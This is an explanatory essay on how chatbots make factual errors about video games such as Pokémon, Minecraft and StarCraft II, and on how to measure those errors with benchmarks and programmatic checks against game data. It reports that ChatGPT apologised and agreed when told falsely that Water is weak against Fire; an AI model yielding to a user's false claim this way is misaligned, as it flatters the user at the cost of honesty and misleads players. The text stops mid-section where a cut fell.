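# Factual errors in chatbot answers about video games, and how to measure them

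## How chatbots answer questions about games, and what they get wrong

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. It runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Players ask chatbots which item opens a door, how much damage a weapon does, or what the latest patch changed. A patch is an update that the game's makers issue after release, and it can alter any of these facts. The chatbots' answers are fluent and specific, but some are wrong. Games are convenient for counting such errors because a right answer usually exists and somebody can look it up.

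### Memory and retrieval

During training, the developer runs a large amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers used in its calculations, so that each actual next word becomes slightly more probable. That text includes wikis, walkthroughs and forum threads about games, but the model keeps no copy of those pages to look up later. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The program adds one of the more probable fragments to the answer, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A chatbot that does this without searching or using documents is answering from memory, and no step checks the answer against the game. If a fact appeared often in the training text, the correct fragment is usually the most probable. If the fact was rare, a number that belongs to a different item may fit the sentence equally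 well, and the wrong answer will read just as smoothly as a correct one.

When a chatbot answers wrongly from memory, it may never have stored the fact in its weights, or it may have stored the fact but failed to recall it for that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether the model could supply it. Then they asked about the same fact in four ways, two of them reversed, and counted it as known only if the model passed all four. Game facts could be tested the same way, starting with a question that Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote for Pokémon Red in *GameBoyWorlds*: which HM (an item that teaches a move) does the player receive from the captain of the S.S. Anne? The answer is HM01, Cut,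 and the reversed question is who gives the player HM01.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", the intermediate text that many current models generate before answering. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model stored but could not produce directly. The gap in storage between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. The share of facts that models never stored is probably larger for games, because a minor item in a minor game may appear only on one fan wiki.

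A chatbot that answers correctly without documents may be guessing rather than remembering. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) contains 300 questions about Minecraft, written from wiki pages that did not exist before April 2025. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose published knowledge cutoff is June 2024, scored 19.8% on them without any documents. It most likely guessed from older rules, for example that new copper tools probably accept an enchantment because iron tools do. Games are regular enough that such guesses are right fairly often, but they produce errors when a game departs from its usual rules.

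Retrieval supplies the model with text related to the question. Thakur and colleagues split 2,642 pages of the Minecraft Wiki into 11,612 passages of about 1,500 characters each. For every question, a search program ranks the passages once by the words they share with the question and once by closeness of meaning, computed from numerical representations of the texts. It then merges the rankings and adds the top five passages to the prompt with the question. The model still generates its answer fragment by fragment, but the passages now influence every prediction.

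On 700 questions answerable from the wiki, retrieval raised the mean score of 27 models from 24.3% to 68.5%. Letting the models request up to two further rounds of search raised it only to 69.3%. The search placed the passage with the answer among the first five in 91% of cases, so missing passages can account for at most nine of the roughly 31 points that the models still lost. The models lost the other points on questions where the passage was in the prompt, because they answered wrongly, gave only half the answer or declined to answer, though overly strict grading may explain a little of the loss.

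A chatbot with search can still answer from memory, which complicates any score it gets. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models still answered a good share of the questions on existing tests of search ability when search was disabled. On one of these tests, BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without search and gained 49.4 points with it, whereas MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without search and gained only 28.5. To tell whether a chatbot read a fact or remembered it, an evaluator has to run the questions with and without search. *SVFSearch* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions about paused frames from gaming videos, allows for three set-ups: a model alone, a model with a fixed retrieval step, and an agent that decides whether to search. Current consumer chatbots with search mostly resemble the agent, so they may answer the same question from memory on one occasion and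 from a wiki on another.

### Why games, and which questions about them

Most facts in a game are rules that a programmer wrote down. There are finitely many of them, and they hold whether or not anyone agrees. Such a complete body of facts can be reasoned about under the closed-world assumption, formalised by Raymond Reiter in 1978, which treats anything not in the body of facts as false. For example, anyone missing from a company's complete staff list does not work there. Most encyclopedias cannot support that inference because they leave out many true things.

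Cabello, Li and Chalkidis (2023), in *PokemonChat*, chose Pokémon for this reason when they audited the ChatGPT of December 2022. In these games, creatures fight each other with attacks, every creature and attack has a type such as Fire or Water, and a chart fixes how far the match-up multiplies the damage. Here is the part of the chart that they used:

| Attacking type | Double damage to | Normal damage to | Half damage to |
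|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Water | Electric | Grass, Fire |
| Fire | Grass | Electric | Fire, Water |
| Water | Fire | Electric | Water, Grass |
| Electric | Water | Fire | Electric, Grass |

Pairing four attacking types with four defending types gives sixteen questions, each with one correct answer. The list of types is also complete, so an evaluator can be certain that there is no Rubber type.

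A complete list of a game's items can rule out an item only for the version it covers. The Minecraft Wiki first documented copper horse armor in July 2025, so even a perfect list from March 2025 would not include it. Thakur and colleagues conclude that an item's absence from older sources does not show that it is absent from the game today. The closed-world assumption, that anything unlisted does not exist, therefore needs a version and a date.

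Many of the questions players ask are matters of opinion that a game's data files can't settle. *ChronoPlay* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts thousands of real questions from player communities into 21 kinds, including whether a game is worth its price, how it compares with similar titles, and what people hope or fear for its future. Some strategy questions also depend on who is asking, such as "Which weapon is easiest to get?", but others can be answered with arithmetic, such as who wins a fight between two creatures with equal stats and one attack each. Questions about undocumented behaviour have answers in the code, but nobody has written them down, so someone has to run the experiment in the game or read the program.

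Test-writers mostly leave out questions that are hard to grade. Ashok and colleagues wrote 100 questions for each of four Pokémon games, each answered by a single fact that the player needs to progress, such as which badge Brock awards (the Boulder Badge). They excluded subjective strategy, optional content and the tables of where wild Pokémon appear. The median answer was three tokens long, a token being a word or part of one. Such questions are easy to grade, but they are narrower than the ones players ask.

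### Kinds of error

The kinds of error below overlap, and one answer can contain several. Distinguishing them is still useful because evaluators use different methods to catch them.

*Misattribution* is giving a unit, building, item or character a property that belongs to another one in the game. When Cabello and colleagues asked ChatGPT which known Pokémon resembled an electric one they had made up, it described Jolteon as an evolved form of Pikachu. Jolteon evolves from Eevee, and Pikachu's evolved form is Raichu. A check that only looks for unknown names would pass this answer, since every name in it is real. Retrieval can cause the same error. GPT-OSS 120B rightly declined to answer a question about Minecraft's Sulfur Cube when given one round of search, but with further rounds it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

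In an *invention*, the model refers to something that does not exist in the game. Thakur and colleagues found this error in the model that wrote their test questions, which produced questions about a Minecraft item called "steel" even though it had wiki pages in its prompt. The researchers reviewed by hand all the questions they meant to be unanswerable and discarded 21 that contained made-up items or mechanics.

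Two more kinds of error appeared in answers to a question about how many armor points copper horse armor provides. Llama 3.3 70B, answering from memory, gave a *wrong number*, eight instead of the four listed on the wiki. Qwen3 32B, with five passages from the older wiki in its prompt, replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide zero points. This is an *outdated answer*, because the item was not in the game until 2025. A newer wiki page would probably fix Qwen's error, but Llama's answer was a guess that doesn't match any version of the game.

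A chatbot can also *carry over* a fact from a sequel or a similar game. Pokémon Red has 151 species. Pokémon Brown is a ROM hack of Red, a fan-made game built by altering the official program, and it adds species from later official games. A chatbot that answered 151 for Brown would be giving Red's number. This is a natural mistake for a model that works from patterns in text, because Brown looks and plays much like Red and far more of the text on the web is about Red.

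In *acceptance of a false premise*, the user says something false and the chatbot goes along with it. Cabello and colleagues told ChatGPT that Water is weak against Fire. It apologised and agreed, although the chart above has Water doing double damage to Fire and Fire doing half damage to Water. Three similar attempts also succeeded. But when they insisted that there was a type named Rubber, ChatGPT kept to its list of types in all five tries. Its resistance to one sort of false premise did not carry over to another, so test-writers can't assume that it will in other models. The model tested is four years old, and its successors may behave differently.

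The last kind is the *harmful omission*, where everything in the answer is true but the missing information would have changed what the player does. Cabello and colleagues described a battle between Charmander, a Fire type, and Squirtle, a Water type, under harsh sunlight. Sunlight strengthens Fire attacks and weakens Water attacks, which gives Charmander the advantage. An answer that explained only why Water beats Fire would contain no false statement about types but would still predict the wrong winner. ChatGPT also denied that the weather mattered much, so its answer was false as well as incomplete. It changed its prediction after a correction.

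### Correct, and faithful to the source

To judge whether any of these answers is wrong, an evaluator needs an *authoritative source*, named in advance, that settles the facts for a stated version of the game. It may be the game's data files, official patch notes or a wiki. The version matters even for simple facts. ChatGPT's list of eighteen Pokémon types was right for the games of 2022 but would be wrong for Pokémon Red, which has fifteen. The evaluator uses the source to write a *reference answer* before testing any model, so that a persuasive wrong answer cannot change what counts as correct.

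*Correctness* is agreement with the reference answer. *Faithfulness*, which applies only with retrieval, is whether the documents the model received support its answer, regardless of whether those documents are true. He and colleagues score both on a scale from zero to two. Under their grading instructions, missing critical information is a major defect in correctness, but an incomplete answer with support rates higher for faithfulness than a complete one without it. The Charmander answer that leaves out the sunlight could therefore score two for faithfulness and zero for correctness.

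An answer can also be correct but unfaithful to the passages the model was given. This happens if none of five passages mentions copper horse armor and the model still correctly answers "four points". *Want Tips For Duskbloods Bosses?* (Walker, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini described bosses from the unreleased game The Duskbloods. Gemini was repeating jokes from Reddit, so its answer was wrong but more or less faithful to its source. Only correctness matters to the player. Faithfulness is mainly useful to whoever has to repair the system, because a faithful error suggests a problem with the documents or the search, while an unfaithful one suggests a problem with the model.

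Evaluators disagree about how to score answers. Some would have a program compare the answers with the game's own data, which leaves no room for a grader's opinion. Others would have people who know the game read the answers, because they notice misleading emphasis or missing warnings that a program would not detect. A third approach gives the reference answer to a second language model, the judge model, which can grade thousands of answers in varied wording at little cost. A fourth uses the chatbot's confidence, estimated for instance from how closely its repeated answers agree, and needs no reference answer.

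These views differ on which source to treat as correct when the data files, the wiki and the on-screen game conflict. They also differ on whether scores on short questions predict errors in the long answers that players read, and on how to score "I don't know".

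## Errors in answers from memory: which games, and why

*Large Language Models are Pretty Good Zero-Shot Video Game Bug Detectors* (Taesiri, Macklon and colleagues, 2022) includes an early quiz on games. The main task was for a model to pick out the bug from a description of events in a game. This requires knowledge of the game, since a long fall kills the player in Grand Theft Auto V but does no damage in Marvel's Spider-Man. So the researchers also wrote 34 multiple-choice and 10 free-form questions about games. Davinci, an OpenAI model of the time, answered 91% correctly.

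They called this an informal analysis, and it is weak evidence about error rates. Multiple choice only requires a model to recognise the right answer, and lucky guesses count as correct. One of the answers they printed as an example of game knowledge is also mostly wrong. In it, Meta's OPT 66B wrote that players level up in Skyrim by earning experience points for killing enemies, completing quests and discovering locations. Skyrim's characters actually level up by improving their skills. The answer is closer to how Fallout 4, a game by the same studio, works, and a reader who had played neither game would not notice the mistake.

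### Two official Pokémon games and two ROM hacks

Ashok and colleagues ran a much more careful check in 2026, using 100 short questions they wrote for each of four Pokémon games. Pokémon Red and Pokémon Crystal are official releases, and fans have written about them in guides, wikis and forums for decades. Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism are ROM hacks, mostly the work of one fan developer, Koolboyman, who built Brown from Red and Prism from Crystal. The hacks keep the controls, menus and general course of the game, in which a professor helps the player at the start and the player then collects badges. The regions, characters and story are new. This lets the researchers ask the same sort of question about games that differ enormously in how much has been written about them online.

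They sent each question in a separate request with only the game's name. They switched search off, and where they couldn't remove a model's tools, they confirmed from the logs that it hadn't used any. People then marked the 1,600 answers as Right, Partially Right or Wrong, based on meaning rather than wording. The table shows strict accuracy, which gives no credit for the 32 Partially Right answers.

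| Model | Red | Crystal | Brown | Prism | Both official games | Both ROM hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 100% | 29% | 29% | 100% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 93% | 8% | 16% | 95% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 92% | 94% | 13% | 15% | 93% | 14% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 61% | 8% | 16% | 60.5% | 12% |

Every model did worse on the ROM hacks, by 48.5 to 83 percentage points. Ashok and colleagues applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the kind of game made no difference. Even for Gemma, which had the smallest gap, that probability is 6.5 × 10⁻²⁵. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the gaps, though the test can't identify the cause.

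A model's score on the famous games was also a poor guide to its score on the obscure ones. Claude Opus 5 beat Gemma by 34.5 points on the official games, but each got 24 of the 200 ROM-hack questions right.

The official scores probably overestimate the models' knowledge too, because the questions cover only what a player needs to know to progress, which every walkthrough explains. A model that scores 100% on these questions could still make errors about the rest of Pokémon Red.

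This table cannot show how often models make up answers. None of its three labels is for abstention, so a model that replied "I don't know" and a model that made up a tunnel would both have received no credit. GPT-5.6-sol failed to give a fully right answer to 142 ROM-hack questions, so at most 142 of its answers were false.

This matters for comparing models, because some decline much more often than others. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counted abstentions separately when it asked 25 models about random entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5 declined 10% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.1 declined 37%. If their successors differ in the same way, Claude Opus 5's lower score on the ROM hacks could be partly due to declining more often, which would do a player less harm than giving wrong directions.

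### Is documentation the reason?

Ashok and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' training text, which they say contained a great deal about Red and Crystal and little about Brown and Prism. A game-playing agent they built on Gemini 3.6 Flash behaved in a way that fits this explanation. On the first frame of Pokémon Red, it planned to trigger the scene with Professor Oak by trying to walk out of Pallet Town, although nothing on the screen suggested this. In Pokémon Brown, where the player has to go to a neighbouring town to get a first Pokémon, it wandered in and out of houses and did not leave the starting town in its first 100 steps.

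The ROM-hack questions may also be harder. The researchers wrote the Brown questions from their own playthrough and accompanying notes, but took the questions for the other three games from walkthroughs. The question "What happens when the player first enters Gravel Town?" (Professor Tim meets the player and takes them to his laboratory) is more open-ended than asking which badge Brock awards. The researchers report no attempt to match the difficulty of the questions across games.

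I expect this to explain only a small part of the gap, because no model got more than 29% of Prism's questions right, even though they came from walkthroughs, as Red's and Crystal's did.

 

Brown's scores are equal to Prism's or up to eight points lower, so the playthrough questions may be slightly harder. But eight points is small compared with a drop of 48.5 or more. Giving the models a walkthrough of each game and asking the same questions again would test this directly. If the models then scored about equally on all four games, the questions would be equally easy.

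Some ROM-hack questions are easy to guess. One asks what the player must collect to light a fireplace in Prism, and the answer is firewood. Even the low scores may therefore come partly from guessing rather than from memory of these games.

Interference from the official games is harder to rule out. When Cabello and colleagues told ChatGPT that there was a Pokémon type named Sound, it disputed this and listed the 18 official types. That answer was right for the official games but would be wrong for Prism, which has a Sound type. Interference can even occur between two well-documented games. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model of that name, describes an example from the original Pokémon games, where a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called Tea, which the originals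 don't contain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the original, spent many hours trying to find the Tea.

If interference caused most of the errors on the ROM hacks, many of the wrong answers would be right for the official games. For example, a model asked which professor helps the player early in Prism would answer Elm, the professor in Crystal, instead of Ilk. An evaluator could count such answers, but the labels Right, Partially Right and Wrong don't distinguish them from other errors.

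### Strategy and adventure games

An obscure game that isn't a copy of a famous one would help separate the two explanations. MicroRTS, a small strategy game that researchers use to test AI players, comes close. *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses five questions from the MicroRTS wiki and five from a wiki for StarCraft II, a very popular strategy game. Nearly all ten ask for a number, such as how long a Base takes to build in MicroRTS (250 time units) or how many hit points a Thor has in StarCraft II, so the two sets are similar in form and lucky guesses are unlikely.

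Eight models from 2024 averaged about 80% on StarCraft II. For MicroRTS, the paper gives an average of "0.15%", which must mean 0.15, or 15%. Only two of the eight models answered any questions correctly, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got all five right. If the other got one right, the average is exactly 0.15.

Ten questions is a very small sample, and those about StarCraft II don't name a version, although patches have changed the game's units. Still, the result favours documentation as the explanation, since the models also did badly on MicroRTS, which has no official original they could have confused it with. Cui and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data included the source of the questions. If so, a single wiki can be enough for one model to answer correctly, even though the six others gave no right answers.

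Broad questions would not have revealed these errors. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, when asked whether they were familiar with StarCraft II, said yes and described its races in general terms. Those answers don't show that either model could give the hit points of a unit such as the Thor.

*FlashAdventure* (2025) includes a small test with questions about particular situations in a few adventure games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of having seen the games in training. GPT-4o showed "contamination and hallucination" in 3 of 10 questions. That count combines remembered facts with made-up ones, so it can't be used as an error rate.

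### Rare facts

Research outside games suggests that models answer poorly about things that seldom appear in their training text. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of training documents that support an answer. Mallen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year using PopQA, a set of questions sorted by the popularity of their subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rarer in their training data.

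A larger model doesn't necessarily solve this. *LMEnt* (2025) compares models of different sizes trained on the same Wikipedia text. Larger models were better at facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for facts with fewer such passages. A fact about Pokémon Brown would almost certainly be in the second group. But these were small models, one of them with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Calderon and colleagues tested the Gemma 3 family over a much wider range of sizes and found that the share of facts a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

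In the strongest models, a fact's rarity affects whether the model can recall it much more than whether the model has stored it. Thinking helped these models most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

A player who asks about an obscure item may therefore gain a lot from turning thinking on, but only if the model has stored the fact. Thinking recovered 5–20% of the facts that models had not stored, and some of those were probably inferences or good guesses. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not hold beyond Wikipedia, whose facts are relatively prominent.

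Models aren't always less accurate about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures how much of the recorded information about a subject a model produces, and how much of what it produces is right. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the information about the least popular subjects and 39% about the most popular, but the share that was right was similar, at 76% and 79%. DeepSeek V3.2 also produced more of the information about the most popular subjects, but the share that was right rose more, from 51% to 63%.

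GPT-5.4 mostly gave less information about obscure subjects, and the information it did give was about as reliable as usual. But a player who asks how to get past a particular door needs one specific fact. The model can't substitute something else it has stored about the same game, so it has to give that fact, decline to answer or get it wrong.

Accuracy depends on how rare the fact is, and even a famous game contains plenty of rare facts. Minecraft is one of the best-documented games, yet the models that Thakur and colleagues tested averaged less than 25% on questions about it when answering from memory. The models and questions differ from those in the Pokémon check, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a chatbot is reliable about everything in a popular game.

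A correct answer about a rare fact may also be incomplete. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests 32 models on little-known facts for which the sources give more than one answer. The strongest models nearly always gave at least one documented answer, but often not all of them. The best open-weight model (one that anybody can download) gave the complete set for 52% of the questions, while open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5%. Many questions about games also have several answers. The thirsty guard accepts Fresh Water, Soda Pop or Lemonade, but a chatbot that names only Lemonade would get full marks on most short quizzes.

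### Facts that share their wording

When a model lacks a rare fact, or can't recall it, a common fact in similar words may take its place. Researchers call this *knowledge overshadowing*. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) sets it out with two groups of statements that have some words in common. Here is how that would apply to Red, which has 15 types, and Brown, which adds a Wood type:

| | Shared words | Distinct words | Right answer |
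|---|---|---|---|
| Common fact | How many types are there in Pokémon | Red | 15 |
| Rare fact | How many types are there in Pokémon | Brown | 16 |

Overshadowing occurs when the model receives the shared words with "Brown" and answers 15. "Brown" has too little influence on the prediction, so the model continues as it would for Red. Overshadowing could also cause misattribution within a single game. ChatGPT's claim that Jolteon evolves from Pikachu, for example, might have arisen because far more text about electric Pokémon concerns Pikachu than Eevee, though one answer isn't enough to confirm this.

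*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) identifies the main cause as the ratio of training text about the better-known game to text about the lesser-known one. If there were 5,000 passages about Red's types and 5 about Brown's, the ratio would be 1,000. On this account, documentation and interference are hardly competing explanations, because Red's facts intrude when there is too little text about Brown. This also explains why the remakes need not cause errors in answers about Pokémon Red, which has plenty of text of its own.

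According to the same paper, larger models can be more prone to overshadowing because they generalise the common pattern more quickly. The Pokémon results show no sign of this, as GPT-5.6-sol did best on both the ROM hacks and the official games. However, OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, and a count of right answers can't show which errors came from overshadowing.

It may be possible to reduce the problem without more training. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a method that looks for an overshadowed part of the prompt before the model answers, then reduces the influence of the dominant part while the model generates its reply. For the question about Brown, that would mean giving more weight to "Brown" and less to what Brown and Red have in common.

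### Familiar names

Models answer questions they could decline partly because training tends to reward guessing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) also found a related mechanism inside the models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal calculations into many simpler patterns. Some of these patterns were active when the model recognised a name as one it could recall facts about, and others when it did not, for instance with an unknown athlete.

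*Do I Know This Entity?* reports that changing the strength of these patterns could make the model refuse questions about people it had facts on, or make up attributes for people it didn't know and would otherwise have declined to discuss. The patterns therefore help cause the refusal or the invention.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and internal patterns for known names suppress that default. This suggests that some invented facts arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model can't supply the particular fact, so it generates a plausible one instead.

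A model can also recognise a name but get the associated fact wrong. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic. Changing the strength of the recognition patterns affected that answer, as it did correct ones.

Robertson and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although they examined only the models' answers, not their internals. They asked models for an overview of about 200 words that included three specified facts. Excluding abstentions, 55% of answers from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to match even the general description of the subject, compared with 12% for the larger commercial models. Errors in the specified facts fell less, from about 52% to 27%, and roughly 40% of the larger models' answers had exactly one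 of the three facts wrong or missing. Better models usually describe the right subject but get a detail wrong, which is harder for a reader to notice than an answer about something else.

A question about Pokémon Prism seems likely to cause this kind of error, because the name "Pokémon" and the series' gyms, badges and professors are very familiar, while facts about Prism are scarce. An evaluator could test this by asking the same question about Prism, about a Pokémon game that doesn't exist, and about a made-up game with no famous word in its title. If the word "Pokémon" suppresses refusals, models should decline less often when it appears, whether or not the game is real.

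## Checking answers by program against the game's own data

If a chatbot says that a Spine Crawler, a defensive building in StarCraft II, has 300 hit points, a program can compare that number with a table taken from the game. The main advantage of this method is that no grader's opinion affects the score. The program gives the same marks every time it runs on the same saved answers, and it can mark thousands of them in seconds. Anyone who disputes a mark can look up the row of the table behind it. If the evaluator finds a mistake in the table, they can correct it and rerun the program to fix every affected mark, whereas human graders would have to reread the answers. Ashok and colleagues had people mark all 1,600 of their answers, although a program could probably have marked the answers to the many questions with reference answers as short as "Boulder Badge".

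The evaluator still has to use human judgement earlier, when choosing a version of the game, picking the facts to ask about and deciding which names mean the same thing. These choices can change scores a lot, but the evaluator can make nearly all of them before testing any model, publish them, and apply them to every model alike.

### From game files to questions

The evaluator first specifies the game version, down to the smallest update. In StarCraft II, the Ghost unit takes up three places in the army under Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes* and two under its *StarCraft II 5.0.16b Hotfix Patch Notes*. A question that names only "patch 5.0.16" could therefore have either answer.

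The next step is to extract tables from that version's files. The GitHub repository *HeroesOfTheStorm Gamedata* does this for another Blizzard game. A script fetches the game every night, extracts its data files and uploads them, usually about eight hours after a patch. Each version has its own tag, so an evaluator can name the version used and others can download the same files.

Some games' data is already available in tables. For example, PokéAPI, a free online database that programs can query, covers the official Pokémon games. It doesn't cover ROM hacks such as Pokémon Prism, so an evaluator would have to extract those facts from the game itself. This is a drawback because models make most of their errors on games like Prism.

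*sc2-techtree 0.1.0* on docs.rs is a single file of StarCraft II data in which every unit, building and ability has a numbered row. The data set's description, *StarCraft II tech tree and dependencies* on docs.rs, asks users to report missing or invalid data and calls the collection script "full of edge cases". The table is also out of date. It gives the Spore Crawler 400 hit points, but Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.14 Patch Notes* list a reduction to 300. An evaluator relying on the table would mark the current value of 300 as wrong, so evaluators should extract the data again or check each value against the patch notes.

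A program can then generate questions from every row by filling in a template such as "How many hit points does a ___ have?" It should skip columns that no player asks about, such as a building's radius. Robertson and colleagues similarly left out images, given names and official websites when they built questions from Wikidata.

Reversed questions need one more check because they can have several correct answers. At least five buildings in the docs.rs table fit the question "Which Zerg building has 850 hit points?", including the Roach Warren and the Baneling Nest. The program can count the matching rows and, if there is more than one, either drop the question or ask for every match.

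A model is also unlikely to have memorised generated questions. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built *HalluLens*, a test based on Wikipedia, to generate new questions for every evaluation so that a published set can't leak into training data. They acknowledge that this makes results harder to reproduce. With game tables, an evaluator can use new questions and still make the results reproducible by publishing the generator after the test, along with its random seed (the number that determines which questions it produces).

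### Matching names and numbers

A program can only compare answers it can read, so the prompt has to specify a format, such as a single number or a list with one name per line. The model's output can still include reasoning before the answer, as long as the program reads only the final answer.

If an answer breaks the format, the program should record that separately instead of dropping the faulty part. Cui and colleagues used a parser for playing MicroRTS that read a model's plan line by line and discarded any line with a formatting error or a skill that didn't exist. That is sensible in a match, where an impossible order is useless, but in a test of knowledge it would remove invented skills before they could be counted as errors.

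Next, the program normalises the names. It removes capitals, punctuation and plural endings, then looks each name up in a list of aliases. This list is essential because the internal names in game files often differ from the names players see. For example, the ability named "Calldown: Extra Supplies" in Blizzard's notes is SUPPLYDROP in the docs.rs table, and Fandom's StarCraft wiki also uses "Calldown: Supplies". Without aliases, a chatbot that used the official name would get no credit.

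Accepting near matches instead of writing a list creates new errors. For example, a program that accepted any name sharing a word with a real ability would match a made-up "Orbital Shield" to Guardian Shield, which belongs to a different unit.

A program must convert numbers to the same units of measurement before comparing them. The docs.rs table gives the Overlord, a slow flying unit, a speed of about 0.645, while Blizzard's notes give 0.9 for its speed before patch 5.0.16. Both are right, because the table uses the game's "Normal" speed setting and competitive matches run 1.4 times as fast (0.645 × 1.4 is 0.90). A program that compared the raw numbers would mark 0.9 wrong.

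After converting the units, the program can allow only a small tolerance for rounding. Patch 5.0.16 lowered the Overlord's speed by about 6%, from 0.9 to 0.85. A tolerance of 10% would accept the outdated answer, while 1% would reject it and still accept values rounded to two decimal places. Whole numbers such as hit points need no tolerance.

### Misattribution or invention?

The same tables can be used to distinguish misattributions from inventions, two of the errors described earlier. Suppose a chatbot claims that a unit has a certain ability. If that pair is in the table, the claim is correct. If the ability is in the data but only other units have it, the claim is a misattribution. If the ability's name appears nowhere in the data, the chatbot may have invented it, and somebody has to check whether the name is an alias missing from the list.

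This check can be applied to the Orbital Command, a building that belongs to the Terrans, StarCraft II's human faction. It stores energy and spends it on three abilities: MULE, which calls down a robot that mines minerals for a short time; Scanner Sweep, which reveals part of the map; and Extra Supplies, which lets a Supply Depot support more units. In a constructed example, an evaluator asks which abilities use the building's energy, and a chatbot lists MULE, Scanner Sweep, Salvage and Orbital Shield.

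| Name in the answer | In the Orbital Command's row? | Elsewhere in the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULE | Yes | Not needed | Correct |
| Scanner Sweep | Yes | Not needed | Correct |
| Salvage | No | Yes | Misattribution |
| Orbital Shield | No | No | Candidate invention |

Salvage, known as a Bunker ability, dismantles a building for a refund. Since patch 5.0.14, players can also salvage a Sensor Tower. The Orbital Command has never had Salvage, so the result is the same before and after that patch. The alias check finds nothing in the game that also goes by the name Orbital Shield, which confirms that it is invented.

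*Precision* is the share of the names the chatbot listed that are correct, here 2/4, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of the reference answer that the chatbot found, here 2/3, or 67%, because it left out Extra Supplies. An evaluator needs both because a chatbot that listed only MULE would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/3, while one that listed every ability in the game would have perfect recall but very low precision.

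Some evaluators combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 4/7, or 57%. The F1 score would be the same if the chatbot had listed a second ability from another unit instead of inventing one, so evaluators also have to report how many abilities were misattributed and how many were invented.

The overall score also depends on how the evaluator combines answers. If a second answer lists only one name, which is correct, its precision is 100%. The average precision of the two answers is 75%, but pooling their names gives three correct out of five, or 60%. The pooled figure is lower because pooling gives longer lists more weight, while averaging counts every question equally.

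The three abilities are current. Neither Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.15 Patch Notes* nor the notes for 5.0.16 and its hotfix add, remove or move any of them. On 1 October, Kicevski (2026) reported in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed* that patch 5.0.17, then on the public test server, undid most of the balance changes in 5.0.16. Reversing those changes would not affect the three abilities, because 5.0.16 did not change them.

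Even so, a program could not have taken the reference answer straight from the docs.rs table. The Orbital Command's row contains seven "abilities", including setting a rally point and the right-click command. Filtering them by energy cost doesn't help, because the table gives all three energy abilities a cost of 0, while an early forum post, *orbital command abilities*, gives each a cost of 50. A program that selected abilities with a cost above zero would have produced an empty reference answer and marked every chatbot wrong. Somebody who knew the game had to notice this and pick the three by hand.

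The row also includes real abilities that don't answer the question. For example, the Orbital Command can lift off and fly, but this costs no energy. If a chatbot lists Lift Off, the program should mark it as irrelevant, not as a misattribution, because the Orbital Command does have that ability.

The right answer also depends on the game mode. As s2editor-guides' *Data Module* explains, each StarCraft II map loads at least one "Mod", a package that defines the units and abilities available on it. Fandom describes three versions of the Orbital Command, and the same four-name answer scores differently against each:

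| Version of the Orbital Command | Reference answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matches between players | MULE, Scanner Sweep, Extra Supplies | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| Co-op missions | MULE, Scanner Sweep | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| Nova Covert Ops, in the map editor | Scanner Sweep, Extra Supplies | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The question therefore has to name the mode as well as the version. Otherwise a model could lose marks for describing the co-op building correctly.

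A name missing from the current data may also come from an older version. Patch 5.0.14 removed Battery Overcharge, an ability of the Nexus, another faction's building. A chatbot that still gives the Nexus this ability is outdated rather than inventing something. The program can catch such cases by searching the tables of earlier versions before it reports a name as a candidate invention.

A person should judge the names that remain, preferably without knowing which model produced them. This takes much less work than grading whole answers, since one decision about a name applies to every answer that contains it.

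### How far chance can move a score

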